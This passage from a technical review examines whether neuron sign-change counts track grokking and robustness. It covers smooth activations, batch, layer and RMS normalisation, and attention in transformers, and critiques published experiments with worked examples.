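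When training moves a GELU neuron's pre-activation z away from zero, the curvature that remains near the data depends on how far z moves. Suppose a neuron with weights of length 1 has z = 0.001 at a data point, so that z changes sign within the neighbourhood and the slope changes by 0.0080 across it. If training moves z to 0.1, the sign change disappears, but the slope still changes by 0.0079. If training moves z to 5, the slope changes by less than a millionth, and the neuron is almost exactly linear there. The count falls by 1 in both cases, so the published GELU curves are compatible with either explanation. A histogram of the pre-activations at each checkpoint would show which case is closer to the truth.

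The border density has a similar problem, because Patel and Montúfar also build it from the surfaces where pre-activations reach a threshold. But their formula suggests a way to adapt it to smooth activations. Averaging a ReLU over Gaussian noise in its bias gives a smooth function whose second derivative is the bell curve ρ. Each neuron's term in the border density is therefore its gradient length multiplied by this second derivative.

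For a GELU network, one could replace ρ(z) with the activation's own curvature, φ(z)|2 − z²|. This would need no added noise, and moving a pre-activation from 0 to 0.1 would barely change its value. The same move would reduce ρ by 86% at σ = 0.05, because the bell curve is much narrower than GELU's bend. Like the original, the adapted measure would ignore how strongly each neuron affects the output, a weakness that the absolute deviation of Gamba and colleagues avoids.

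### Activation choice and grokking

The choice of activation can determine whether a network groks, and no activation is best in every setting. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained four-layer MLPs on 20% of the possible examples of addition modulo 97. They used two sets of hyperparameters, with five random seeds for each activation, and later repeated the comparison on multiplication. The table shows how many runs grokked within 400,000 steps, and the average delay between reaching 99% training accuracy and 99% test accuracy.

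| Task and settings | GELU | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition: width 256, learning rate 0.01, weight decay 0.002 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 (266,000 steps) | 3 of 5 (243,000 steps) |
| Addition: width 512, learning rate 0.03, weight decay 0.0005 | 5 of 5 (45,600 steps) | 5 of 5 (196,800 steps) | 2 of 5 (188,000 steps) |
| Multiplication: width 512, weight decay 0.001 | 5 of 5 (24,400 steps) | 5 of 5 (93,200 steps) | 3 of 5 (102,700 steps) |

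On addition, GELU had the fewest successes in the first setting but was by far the fastest in the second. The averages leave out runs that never grokked, so they make tanh in particular look better than it was.

Manir and Rupa attribute the reversal to weight decay that was too strong for the GELU network to memorise the training data. This is supported by a separate experiment at width 512, in which GELU networks grokked quickly with a weight decay of 0.001 but could not memorise the data at 0.002. But the two addition settings also differ in width and learning rate, so the table alone is not enough to establish the cause.

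They also compared the size of the weights when each network grokked, using one run per configuration. The root-mean-square weight was 0.0225 for GELU and 0.0219 for ReLU, but ReLU took 6.9 times as long to grok. They conclude that the activation affects how fast the weights reach a threshold, but not the threshold itself. However, this GELU run had twice the weight decay of the ReLU run. The GELU run with the same weight decay as the ReLU run grokked at 0.0236 after a delay of 54,000 steps, so ReLU took 3.3 times as long.

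The average also covers all parameters, including the embeddings, the learned vectors that represent the 97 numbers. If the embeddings start with a variance of 1 and the other weights have common default values, the initial average for these layer sizes is 0.209, exactly the value Manir and Rupa report. The weights outside the embeddings would then start at only about 0.026, and most of the fall would come from shrinking embeddings. Smaller embeddings make the first hidden layer's pre-activations smaller, unless that layer's weights grow to compensate.

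Near zero, GELU(z) is approximately ½(z + 0.8z²). Salah and Yevick (2024), in *Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry*, studied activations of this form, x + ax², in a small MLP learning addition modulo 27. The network grokked sooner as they raised a from 0.1 to 5. It also grokked with x² alone, but not with the odd functions x³ and x²·sign(x). Test accuracy rose and stayed high with the even function |x³|.

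An even component helps because modular addition requires the network to combine its two inputs. Suppose a neuron computes u + v, where u depends on the first input and v depends on the second. Squaring the sum gives u² + 2uv + v². If u and v are cosine waves, the product uv contains a wave that depends on the sum of the two inputs, which is what the task requires. The cube of u + v has no uv term.

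Salah and Yevick conclude that fast grokking requires an even activation. ReLU, GELU and SiLU are not even, but each is x/2 plus an even function, which is |x|/2 for ReLU and a smooth version of it for the other two. Tanh is odd, but tanh networks grokked in some of Manir and Rupa's runs. This may be because their networks have biases, since the cube of u + v + c, where c is the bias, contains the term 6cuv. A tanh neuron likewise produces a uv term only if its bias shifts its input away from zero, into the curved part of tanh. The crossing count around a data point would therefore count the tanh neurons that contribute least to the uv term.

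For the activation x², the sign of the pre-activation does not affect the output, and the second derivative is 2 everywhere. A crossing marks the point where the neuron's output is lowest and does not indicate where the function bends. Networks with this activation can grok, so grokking does not require curvature to be concentrated at the zeros. Salah and Yevick tracked the entropy of the weights during training but did not measure local complexity, so whether the crossing count also falls in these networks is an open question.

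Different activations can still lead to similar solutions. When Manir and Rupa decomposed the learned embeddings into waves of different frequencies, the five strongest frequencies accounted for 74.7% of the total in a GELU network and 75.6% in a ReLU network. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found that ReLU MLPs with one hidden layer learn input weights shaped like square waves, while earlier work had found cosine waves in other networks. In both cases, the phase of a neuron's output weights was the sum of the phases of its two sets of input weights.

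Swaroop also built networks from ideal waves to see which shape suits which activation. With 128 ReLU neurons, square-wave input weights gave 79.7% accuracy and cosines gave 74.8%. With quadratic neurons, cosines did better, at 99.97% against 98.6%. The activation therefore seems to affect the shape of the weights more than it affects the method of computation. This is evidence that networks with different activations learn the task in a similar way, but it does not show that their crossing counts fall for the same reason.

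In these ReLU networks, region borders may run close to many data points after grokking. Each of the two numbers being added contributes a weight of about 0.45 or −0.45 to a typical neuron, and the bias contributes about 0.009. For roughly half of all pairs, the two weights have opposite signs and nearly cancel, which leaves a pre-activation of about 0.009, compared with about 0.9 or −0.9 when the signs match. The neuron's weight vector has a length of about 6.3, so its border is about 0.0015 from the data points where the weights cancel and about 0.14 from the others. The learned weights are only approximately square waves, so the real distances will vary. But the crossing count around the data could well stay high, or even rise, as such a network groks, which is the opposite of what region migration predicts.

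## What do normalisation layers do to the regions and to the count?

A normalisation layer rescales the numbers passing through a network to keep them in a standard range. Humayun and colleagues left such layers out of the image classifiers in which they found delayed robustness, but most modern networks use them. Batch normalisation takes its scale from a batch of examples, while layer normalisation and RMS normalisation compute a separate scale for each input. A trained ReLU network with batch normalisation still has exact linear regions. With layer or RMS normalisation, the network still has borders between regions, but its function is curved within each region.

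### Batch normalisation during and after training

Batch normalisation replaces a neuron's pre-activation z with

z′ = γ(z − μ)/σ + β,

and the ReLU then acts on z′. During training, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of z over the current mini-batch. (This σ has nothing to do with the bias noise in the border density.) The network learns γ and β, which start at 1 and 0.

After training, batch normalisation uses fixed averages instead of the batch's μ and σ, so it is affine. For example, if z = 2x + 1, μ = 5, σ = 4, γ = 1 and β = 0, then z′ = (2x + 1 − 5)/4 = 0.5x − 1. This is an ordinary neuron with a weight of 0.5 and a bias of −1, so the network has exact regions that SplineCam could trace.

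During training, the borders depend on which examples share the batch. The neuron above switches at x = 2, but in a batch where μ = 7 it would switch at x = 3. In *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) avoid this by fixing one reference batch and using its statistics for every input. The resulting function is piecewise affine and agrees with the training computation on the examples in that batch.

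With batch normalisation, the partition can change greatly depending on whether the network uses stored averages or the statistics of a batch. In standard implementations, the stored averages start at a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so an untrained network that uses them has almost the same borders as one without batch normalisation. If the same network uses batch statistics, every first-layer border passes through the batch's mean. With two inputs and 128 neurons, the borders are then 128 lines through one point, which make 256 regions, whereas 128 lines can make up to 8,257.

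The crossing count should be computed with fixed normalisation statistics. If the network is still in training mode and the fifty corners around one data point form the batch, μ for each first-layer neuron equals the neuron's value at that point, because the corners lie symmetrically around it. While β is zero, every first-layer neuron then has positive values at some corners and negative values at others, however small r is. The count would equal the number of neurons and contain no information about the network.

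### Why the borders move towards the data

Humayun and colleagues explain the effect of batch normalisation using an earlier proof by Balestriero and Baraniuk. With β = 0, a neuron switches where w·v = μ, so the distance from an input v to the neuron's border is |w·v − μ|/‖w‖. Batch normalisation sets μ to the batch mean of w·v, which minimises the average squared distance over the batch. The minimum is σ²/‖w‖², where σ² is the variance of w·v over the batch.

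If a neuron has one input, weight w = 1 and a border at 0, the average squared distance from the border to data at 4, 5, 6 and 9 is 39.5. Batch normalisation moves the border to the mean of the data, 6, which reduces the average to 3.5, the variance of the data. A larger weight does not change this, because σ, the standard deviation of the neuron's pre-activation, grows in the same proportion.

*The Provable Unsupervised Learning Rule Known as Batch Normalization* (Riedi, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2026) describes the effect as a form of learning without labels, because the borders' positions depend on neither the labels nor the loss. The paper proves that random borders anchored in this way are likely to separate clusters of low-dimensional data before training begins.

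However, a border that separates two clusters need not be close to any data point. If half the data are at −1 and half at 1, a border at the mean, 0, is at a distance of 1 from every point, so the average squared distance is 1 and the crossing count around the data is zero. Moving the border to 1 would raise the average squared distance to 2, but the neuron would then switch at half of the data points. Minimising the average squared distance can therefore lower the crossing count. It raises the count only if many points lie near the mean in the direction of w, as they do when the values of w·v follow a bell curve.

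### What the learned shift changes

A neuron's border passes through the batch mean only when β = 0. Qi and colleagues show that a learned β moves the border to a distance of |β/γ|·σ/‖w‖ from the mean (ignoring the small constant that prevents division by zero). The average squared distance from the data points to the border is then 1 + (β/γ)² times its minimum. The following table also shows how many data points remain very close to the border if w·v is normally distributed.

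| Size of β/γ | Average squared distance, compared with β = 0 | Points very close to the border, compared with β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 61% |
| 2 | 5 | 14% |
| 3 | 10 | 1% |

*Training Dynamics of Deep Network Linear Regions* argues that batch normalisation keeps each layer's borders close to the mini-batch even when training would otherwise move them away. This is guaranteed at the start of training, but later the network can move its borders away from the data by learning larger values of the shift β, which the distance formula of Humayun and colleagues leaves out.

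Batch normalisation cancels the ordinary bias by subtracting the batch mean. Qi and colleagues point out that without batch normalisation, the biases can always be chosen so that a window around the data lies in a single region. With it, the layer has a minimum number of regions in a window around the batch mean, and that minimum depends on the shifts, the spread of the batch and the directions of the weights.

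Qi and colleagues then counted the regions exactly in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They trained networks of three widths on three two-dimensional datasets of 200 points each, with ten random seeds, and counted the regions in a square around the mean of the data. The table gives the averages for the widest networks, which had 128 neurons.

| Dataset | Without batch normalisation | With batch normalisation |
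|---|---|---|
| Gaussian Quantiles | 2,238 | 6,552 |
| Two Moons | 3,968 | 6,784 |
| Random Uniform | 2,953 | 5,830 |

At most 128 of the extra regions in each row can come from extra borders entering the square. At least 95% come from borders crossing one another inside it, so counting borders would miss nearly all of this difference. In larger networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, where exact counting is not feasible, the researchers also found that batch normalisation brought more borders into windows around the batch mean.

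The exact counts cover only the beginning of training. With batches of 64, a hundred passes through 200 examples take about 400 steps. Adam changes each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step, here 0.0001, so β could hardly have moved further than 0.04 from zero. The borders were therefore still very close to the mean, where the square was centred. These experiments confirm the geometry for small shifts, but they can't show whether training later produces shifts large enough to move the borders away.

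### The runs with batch normalisation

Humayun and colleagues repeated their CIFAR10 experiment with a CNN that had batch normalisation after every convolution but was otherwise trained the same way. The crossing count was higher, its first descent disappeared, and accuracy on adversarial examples no longer rose late in training. In their summary of interventions, they list delayed robustness as "does not occur/significantly delayed" for both this CNN and a ResNet18 on CIFAR10.

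In a ResNet18 trained on the full ImageNet dataset, also with batch normalisation, the count around test images kept rising throughout training, with no sign of region migration.

They summarise these results by saying that batch normalisation removes grokking. But they also report that the CIFAR10 count rises steadily at first and then falls "after a while", although it remains higher than without batch normalisation. The precursor likewise says that batch normalisation "largely" removes the second descent. Some late simplification therefore seems to survive in the CNN.

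If so, the CNN also shows that a late fall in the count is not enough to produce robustness. Its count fell, but delayed robustness did not appear during the run. The remaining borders may have been too dense, or the slope near the images may have stayed large compared with the margin.

Another possibility is that batch normalisation postpones the late phase. If a layer's weights double, μ and σ double too, and the output of the batch normalisation stays the same. Only the direction of a neuron's weight vector therefore affects the function. The gradient is at right angles to the weight vector, so a plain gradient step always makes the vector longer. As it grows, a step of the same size turns it by a smaller angle. Adam's steps are not exactly at right angles, but a similar slowdown is likely. Humayun and colleagues used no weight decay on CIFAR10, so nothing counteracted the growth. The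 late phase might then need many more steps than in the network without batch normalisation.

Another explanation is that batch normalisation only raises the baseline of the measure. The precursor found higher counts around random points as well as around training and test images, and attraction towards the data alone would not obviously cause the increase around random points. With a higher baseline, networks with and without batch normalisation could have equal counts at different stages of training. But a higher baseline cannot explain why robustness did not rise, because robustness is measured separately.

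For the CIFAR10 CNN, the evidence therefore fits a weaker or later phase better than one that has disappeared. The ImageNet run is less informative, because the ascent generally lasts until a network has fitted its training set, and a ResNet18 is usually too small to fit all 1.28 million ImageNet training images. Its count might have kept rising without batch normalisation too, and Humayun and colleagues report no such run for comparison.

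### Layer and RMS normalisation turn flat borders into cones

Layer normalisation and RMS normalisation work on one input at a time, and they do the same thing during training and afterwards. RMS normalisation divides a vector x with d entries by its root-mean-square value:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = ‖x‖/√d.

Here γ holds one learned factor per entry, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and adds a learned shift. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), all modern large language models, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, use RMS normalisation.

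Suppose a ReLU neuron receives the output of an RMS normalisation layer. If its weights w already include the factors γ, its pre-activation is √d w·x/‖x‖ + b. Setting this to zero and multiplying by ‖x‖ gives the neuron's border:

√d w·x + b‖x‖ = 0.

If b = 0, the neuron's boundary is the hyperplane w·x = 0, which passes through the origin. Otherwise, dividing the equation by √d‖w‖‖x‖ shows that the cosine of the angle between x and w must equal −b/(√d‖w‖), so the boundary is a cone around w with its tip at the origin. If |b| > √d‖w‖, no angle satisfies the equation, and the neuron never switches.

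For example, a neuron with two inputs, weights w = (1, 0) and bias b = −1 switches where the cosine of the angle between w and x is 1/√2. This happens at 45 degrees on either side of the positive first axis, so the neuron's border consists of two rays from the origin. Its pre-activation is 0.26 at both x = (2, 1) and x = (20, 10).

Layer normalisation produces a similar border, because it subtracts the mean and divides by the length of the resulting vector. Adding the same number to every entry of x does not change the output, so the cone extends indefinitely in that direction. The layer's learned shift also acts as a bias, so the border can be a cone even if the neuron has no bias of its own.

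Between borders, where no neuron switches, a ReLU network with either kind of normalisation is not affine, because dividing by ‖x‖ bends the output as x changes direction. It is close to affine in a small neighbourhood, though. Moving a vector of length 1 by 0.005 makes the normalised vector depart from a straight-line approximation by an amount on the order of 0.005², or 0.000025, relative to its length. The ReLU's slope still changes abruptly at the cone, so a sign change marks a kink, which it does not with GELU.

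### Scaling the radius with the activations

Multiplying x by any positive number does not change its RMS-normalised version, or anything the network computes from that version. (A tiny constant in the denominator makes this slightly inexact for very small x.) The angle between x and a border also stays the same, so the distance from x to the border grows in proportion to ‖x‖. A fixed radius therefore covers a smaller range of angles as the activations grow.

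The following table shows a point whose direction is 0.004 radians from the nearest border, assuming that one of the steps goes straight towards that border.

| Length of x | Distance to border | Counted with r = 0.005? | Counted with r = 0.005‖x‖? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 0.04 | No | Yes |
| 100 | 0.4 | No | Yes |

The network's output is the same in all three rows. If borders are spread evenly over the angles near the data, a tenfold growth in activations lowers the count at a fixed radius by about 90%. On a graph, this drop would look like a second descent.

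The remedy is to set r = ρ‖x‖ for each point, with the same ρ throughout training. The corners x ± r v_p are then ‖x‖ times the corners around the unit vector x/‖x‖, and RMS normalisation removes the factor ‖x‖. For layer normalisation, r should be proportional to the length of x after subtracting the mean of its entries, and the entries of each direction v_p should sum to zero. Otherwise, part of each step from x to a corner goes in a direction that the layer ignores.

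This correction is unnecessary when the neighbourhood is in pixel space, because training does not change the scale of the images. If the first layer makes its outputs ten times larger, the neighbourhood carried forward through it grows with them. The correction is needed when researchers place the neighbourhood around something learned, such as an embedding or the input to an inner layer. Weight decay can shrink embeddings, so a fixed radius then covers a wider range of angles, and the count may rise even though the function has not changed.

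The scaling also matters for the massive activations described by Fahradyan and colleagues, which move a layer's input away from the layer's borders. If all the entries of the input grow by the same factor, RMS normalisation cancels the growth. If one entry grows much more than the others, the input's direction changes, and the network's output can change too. Using a radius proportional to ‖x‖ removes the effect of uniform growth from the count but keeps the effect of a change in direction.

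### Grokking in networks with normalisation

Normalisation does not remove grokking in general, since many networks with layer normalisation still grok. *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization* (2026) compares transformers with and without layer normalisation on a task with modulus 97, using five random seeds. Without it, the transformer did not grok within 100,000 epochs. With it, grokking began after about 8,000 epochs, or 7,500 if the layer also had its learned scale and shift. A training penalty proposed in the paper made the transformer without layer normalisation grok after about 14,500 epochs, so layer normalisation helped but was not essential.

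Manir and Rupa trained a transformer with layer normalisation on modular addition, and it grokked with all five seeds. The average delay was 50,800 steps, close to the 45,600 of their wider GELU MLP, which had no normalisation, though the two networks used different optimisers. In another experiment, an eight-layer MLP with layer normalisation grokked in three of five runs, while a plain four-layer MLP never did. This comparison does not isolate the effect of normalisation, because the deeper network was also twice as wide and had residual connections.

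In other settings, layer normalisation can hinder grokking. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes a network without layer normalisation that generalised quickly and consistently when its weights were periodically rescaled to their original size. The rescaling kept the effective learning rate high, meaning that each step stayed large relative to the weights. With layer normalisation added, a high effective learning rate was no longer enough to induce grokking. The paper proposes an explanation specific to attention, the operation that determines how much each position in a transformer's input draws on the others. On this account, layer normalisation made the inputs to attention much larger, so attention concentrated on few positions and became harder to train.

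Normalisation also changes what controls the delay before grokking. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports experiments that held the overall size of the weights at chosen values during training. In a one-layer attention model without normalisation, the delay grew exponentially with that size. The fitted exponent was 15.45, so increasing the weights by a tenth of the reference size multiplied the delay by about 4.7. With layer normalisation, holding one group of weights above the size it usually has at grokking lengthened the delay by a factor of about two at most. Both models grok, but an explanation based on shrinking weights may therefore work for only one of them.

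These results contradict a general claim that normalisation removes grokking, but not the CIFAR10 runs, which concern batch normalisation and the robustness of image classifiers. The results here are for layer normalisation and ordinary test accuracy, mostly on arithmetic. Batch normalisation positions region borders relative to the data. Layer normalisation cannot do this directly, because it normalises each example separately.

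Layer normalisation may affect whether a falling complexity measure gives advance warning. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) reports that, in a transformer without layer normalisation, 88% of the compression of internal representations took place before grokking. With layer normalisation, most of it came afterwards. The researchers had predicted that the cause was insensitivity to the scale of the input. That prediction failed, because 90% of the compression still came before grokking when they applied RMS normalisation to the embeddings alone. RMS normalisation before every layer, as in language models, could still have a different effect.

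Local complexity differs from compression of representations, but layer normalisation could affect the crossing count in the same way. If the count's late fall also came after grokking in networks with layer normalisation, it could not serve as an early sign of generalisation there, even though it preceded generalisation in the networks without normalisation.

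## What does the count measure in a transformer?

A ReLU network with normalisation layers still has kinks that the crossing count can record, but attention makes a transformer's function nonlinear even where no neuron switches on or off. When Humayun and colleagues applied the crossing count to transformers, they counted sign changes only in the MLP layers.

### How attention removes linear regions

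A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words, characters or other symbols) and represents each one by a learned vector, its embedding. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query q, a key k and a value v. The score of token j for token i is q_i·k_j, usually divided by a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output for token i is the weighted average of the values:

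output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, where a_ij = e^(q_i·k_j) / Σ_l e^(q_i·k_l).

Each layer runs several of these attention heads side by side, and an MLP then processes each token separately.

If the weights a_ij were constants, the output would be linear in the tokens. But the weights change smoothly with the tokens, so the output is generally curved everywhere. For example, suppose a token is a single number x and attends to itself and to a second token fixed at zero. If all three matrices are the identity, the scores are x² and 0, and the output is

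f(x) = x·e^(x²) / (e^(x²) + 1).

| x | Weight on x | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.12 |
| 1.4 | 0.88 | 1.23 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The slope more than doubles between 0 and 1.4 and then falls towards 1. No neuron has a threshold on this curve, so the crossing count is zero at every x.

Adding a ReLU MLP after the attention layer does not restore the linear regions. A neuron with pre-activation f(x) − 0.5 switches on at about x = 0.77, and its output is zero to the left of that point and curved to the right. The crossing count correctly detects the kink but, unlike in a plain ReLU network, a count of zero does not guarantee that the network is affine in the neighbourhood.

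### Holding the attention weights fixed

If the attention weights are fixed, the output of an attention layer is linear in the value vectors. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) uses this to rewrite a language model's computation for one input. Golden fixes the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation layers and the nonlinear factor of each activation function at their values for that input. The model then reduces to one matrix per token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results gives the output vector. For models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, the output computed this way had a relative error of about one part in a million at 32-bit precision.

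In the example with two tokens, the attention weight at x = 1 is 0.731, so the fixed-weight map is 0.731x. This map gives the correct output at x = 1, but at x = 1.1 it gives 0.804 instead of 0.847 because it ignores the change in the weight. Golden likewise notes that his matrices reproduce the output only at the input for which he computed them. Each input has its own linear map, so no single map holds over a region, and there are no borders to count.

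### Borders in the hard-attention limit

Attention does have borders if the highest-scoring token receives all the weight, which is called hard attention. Softmax approaches this limit if the scores are divided by a temperature τ that goes to zero. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) describes two versions of hard attention, which differ only when tokens tie for the highest score. Unique hard attention chooses the leftmost tied token, and average hard attention divides the weight equally among the tied tokens.

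Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, describe the borders exactly for the case in which the keys are fixed and only the query varies. The space of queries then divides into a power diagram. This is a map of which site is nearest, except that each site has a weight to subtract from the squared distance. Here the sites are the keys and the weights are their squared lengths. Since

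‖q − k‖² − ‖k‖² = ‖q‖² − 2q·k,

the site with the smallest result is the key with the highest score. The borders are flat, and within each cell the output is constant and equal to the value of the winning token.

The output of hard attention can jump at the border between two regions, whereas in a ReLU network only the slope changes there. For example, if the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and their values are 3 and 7, the output of hard attention jumps from 3 to 7 where the query crosses the line q₁ = q₂.

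The borders can also be curved, because in self-attention the keys depend on the input as well. Suppose a token a = (a₁, a₂) attends to itself and to a fixed token at (2, 0), again with identity matrices. The scores are a₁² + a₂² and 2a₁, which are equal on a circle of radius 1 centered at (1, 0). The fixed token scores higher inside the circle, and a scores higher outside it. Su and Liu note that the borders are generally quadratic when both queries and keys depend on the input.

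An attention head can also produce the same kink as a ReLU neuron. Suppose one token has score λx and value x, and another has score 0 and value 0. The output is x·s(λx), where s is the logistic function. This is SiLU at λ = 1, and it approaches ReLU as λ grows. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (Gu, Yang and Zhou, 2026) uses attention in this way to compute maxima. It proves that transformers with hard attention can reproduce any continuous piecewise linear function on a bounded set of inputs, and that softmax transformers can approximate it as closely as desired. A count of MLP sign changes would miss every kink produced by attention.

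Softmax transformers are not piecewise linear, so Gu and colleagues define their number of regions indirectly. Under their definition, an architecture can realise at least n regions if it can approximate, to any accuracy, a piecewise linear function with n regions. This number can grow exponentially with depth. However, it describes what an architecture could compute with suitable weights, so it can't be used to track how one network changes during training.

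Su and Liu derive how the largest possible number of regions grows when one token varies and the rest of the sequence supplies fixed keys. It grows as N^(min(H, d − 1)·L) for N tokens, H heads, L layers and vectors of length d. With 12 heads, 12 layers and vectors longer than 12, this is N^144, so doubling the length of the sequence multiplies the maximum by about 2 × 10^43. The result assumes hard attention, ReLU MLPs and no normalisation. Su and Liu reach the maximum by choosing weights that fold the input space repeatedly, as in the older constructions for ReLU networks. ReLU networks typically have far fewer regions than their maximum, and the same may be true of transformers.

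The softmax temperature τ does not change which token scores highest, so the borders where two tokens tie for the highest score are the same as in hard attention. How well hard attention approximates the output depends on δ, the gap between the two highest scores. Su and Liu prove that the output differs from the top token's value by at most D(N − 1)e^(−δ/τ), where N is the number of tokens and D is the largest distance between the top token's value and any other. For 256 tokens and τ = 1, a gap of 10 guarantees an error below 1.2% of D. With a gap of 1, the bound is 94 times D, which is too large to be useful. Hard borders therefore describe a head better the more it concentrates on one token.

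Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, keep the piecewise linear picture for the MLPs and treat attention as a separate mechanism. If the input is a single token, softmax gives it a weight of 1 whatever its score, so attention is linear. With more tokens, attention can move a token's vector from one part of the piecewise linear structure to another. They also show that the model's last layer divides its input space into a power diagram, with one cell for each possible next token. The borders of those cells are decision boundaries, and the next-token scores are the same affine functions on both sides, so regions of this kind are unrelated to the density of kinks. They note that counting regions does not by itself make a model interpretable.

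### The modular-addition and GPT measurements

Humayun and colleagues computed the crossing count in the GELU MLP layers of two kinds of transformer. The corners of each neighbourhood pass through the attention layers before the MLPs, so attention affects where the MLP neurons change sign. But the count does not include ties between attention scores or the curvature of attention.

In a transformer learning modular addition, the count fell as the network grokked. Humayun and colleagues call this region migration, but their evidence is a curve of the count over time. It shows that fewer neurons changed sign near the data, but it cannot show where those sign changes went. They say the migration occurs during grokking, which is a weaker claim than their general one that the count falls before grokking.

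The other model was a GPT, a transformer with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer, trained to predict each character in Shakespeare's works from the preceding ones. The second descent in the count began before test accuracy peaked and continued while accuracy on adversarial examples rose. Humayun and colleagues made these examples by applying PGD to the token embeddings, changing each coordinate by at most ε = 0.03.

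They also mapped the count on a plane through three random training points in the embedding space. They computed it at each point of a 512 × 512 grid, separately for the MLP in each of the 12 layers.

| Training step | Phase | Where the count was high |
|---|---|---|
| 197 | Peak of the ascent | Across the plane, especially close to the training points |
| 372,759 | Second descent | Away from the training points, especially in deeper layers |

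Humayun and colleagues conclude that region migration occurs in large language models too and leads to delayed robustness. They report that robustness came earlier with 12 layers than with 6, though they show no curves for this comparison. On their project page, they call local complexity a progress measure that does not depend on the model, the data or the training method.

The maps support part of this conclusion. They show that the sign changes were arranged differently late in training, which the average count alone could not establish. But the maps cap the count at 150, so they can't show how much it changed where it was higher. Unlike the SplineCam slices for MNIST, they also don't show the model's decision boundary, so it is unknown whether the sign changes that moved away from the three points gathered at a boundary.

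The earlier map comes from a training step about 0.05% of the way to the later map's step. Comparing the two maps therefore does not show whether the rearrangement happened when robustness began to rise.

Results from one small character-level model are also limited evidence about large language models, which learn from far more varied text and often use SwiGLU and RMS normalisation instead of GELU and layer normalisation. Fahradyan and colleagues later found a similar fall in several transformers, so the fall is probably not unique to this model. It is less clear what the fall means, partly because a neighbourhood in embedding space differs from a neighbourhood of an image.

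### Neighbourhoods that contain no text

Slightly changing every pixel of a photograph still produces an image that a camera could have taken or an attacker could submit. But slightly changing every coordinate of a character's embedding usually produces a vector that corresponds to no character. An attacker who can only type has to replace one character with another, which is a jump to a different embedding.

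A model could therefore be robust to small changes in its embeddings and still be easy to fool with a spelling mistake. Suppose the letters a and b have the embeddings 0 and 1, and a classifier's answer changes at 0.5. The function may be flat within 0.4 of both letters, so changes smaller than that have no effect, but replacing a with b still changes the answer. The PGD results for the GPT model show robustness to attackers who can alter its internal vectors, who are much less common than attackers who can alter its text.

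The problem is clearest for modular addition. With modulus 97, as in the experiments of Power and colleagues, there are only 97² = 9,409 possible pairs of numbers, and the network's accuracy depends only on its outputs at those pairs. One could add or remove kinks between the pairs without changing any answer. Learning the rule may still make the function simpler between the pairs, but the answers do not depend on that simplicity to be correct.

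This objection is weaker for the inner layers. Attention adds information from the surrounding text to each character's vector, so the inner layers receive many different vectors for the same character, some of them close together. A small neighbourhood there could contain vectors that other sentences produce. But the GPT maps and attacks change the token embeddings, so the neighbourhood that reaches an inner layer is produced by those artificial changes and may not extend in the directions in which real text varies.

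### Embeddings that move during training

A transformer learns its embeddings, so the data points move during training, and a plane through three of them can pass through a different part of the embedding space at each step. The GPT maps at steps 197 and 372,759 may therefore show different planes, even if they use the same three pieces of text.

The size of the embeddings matters too. Many GPT implementations initialize embedding entries with a standard deviation of 0.02. Humayun and colleagues do not give theirs, so the following illustration assumes a standard deviation that starts at 0.02 and grows, vectors of 768 entries, and the usual radius of r = 0.005 around one token.

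| Standard deviation of entries | Length of embedding | Radius as a share of length | Largest PGD change as a share of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.9% | 150% |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.18% | 30% |
| 1 | 28 | 0.018% | 3% |

At first, the attack could move an embedding further than the embedding's length, which may be enough to make it look like a different character. After the entries had grown to 1, the same attack could change the embedding by only 3%. If the vectors that later layers add also grow, layer normalisation, part of the usual GPT design, cancels this growth. The model's predictions then hardly change, but the crossing count falls and accuracy under PGD rises.

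This growth could produce the combination that Humayun and colleagues attribute to region migration. They trained the GPT without weight decay, so nothing kept pulling the embeddings towards zero. Whether the embeddings grew, and by how much, is unknown. Scaling the radius with the length of the vector, as for other normalised inputs, would remove this effect from the count. The attack would need a similar correction, such as an ε proportional to the distance between a character's embedding and its nearest neighbour.

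Growth alone does not easily explain the GPT maps, where the count was high away from the training points and low near them at the same step. But a plane through three embeddings also contains points much closer to the origin than the embeddings. A fixed radius covers a wider range of directions at those points, which could raise the count there in a model with layer normalisation. The maps would have to be repeated with a scaled radius to test whether this explains the difference.

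### One token or the whole sequence

For an image classifier, a data point is one image. For a transformer, it could be one token's embedding or the embeddings of a whole sequence. Humayun and colleagues do not specify which they used for the GPT model, and the choice affects what a given radius means.

In a 256-token sequence, a step of 0.005 moves a token by the full 0.005 if the neighbourhood surrounds only that token. If the neighbourhood surrounds the whole sequence, a step of the same size in a random direction is spread over all 256 tokens, so each one typically moves by 0.005/√256, or about 0.0003. An MLP neuron that depends mainly on its own token is then much less likely to change sign.

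Attention also changes the comparison. If a head gives every token the same weight, its output is the average of the tokens' values. The table shows the effect when each token's value is its own vector.

| Change to the sequence | Movement of each changed token | Movement of the average |
|---|---|---|
| One token, by 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.00002 |
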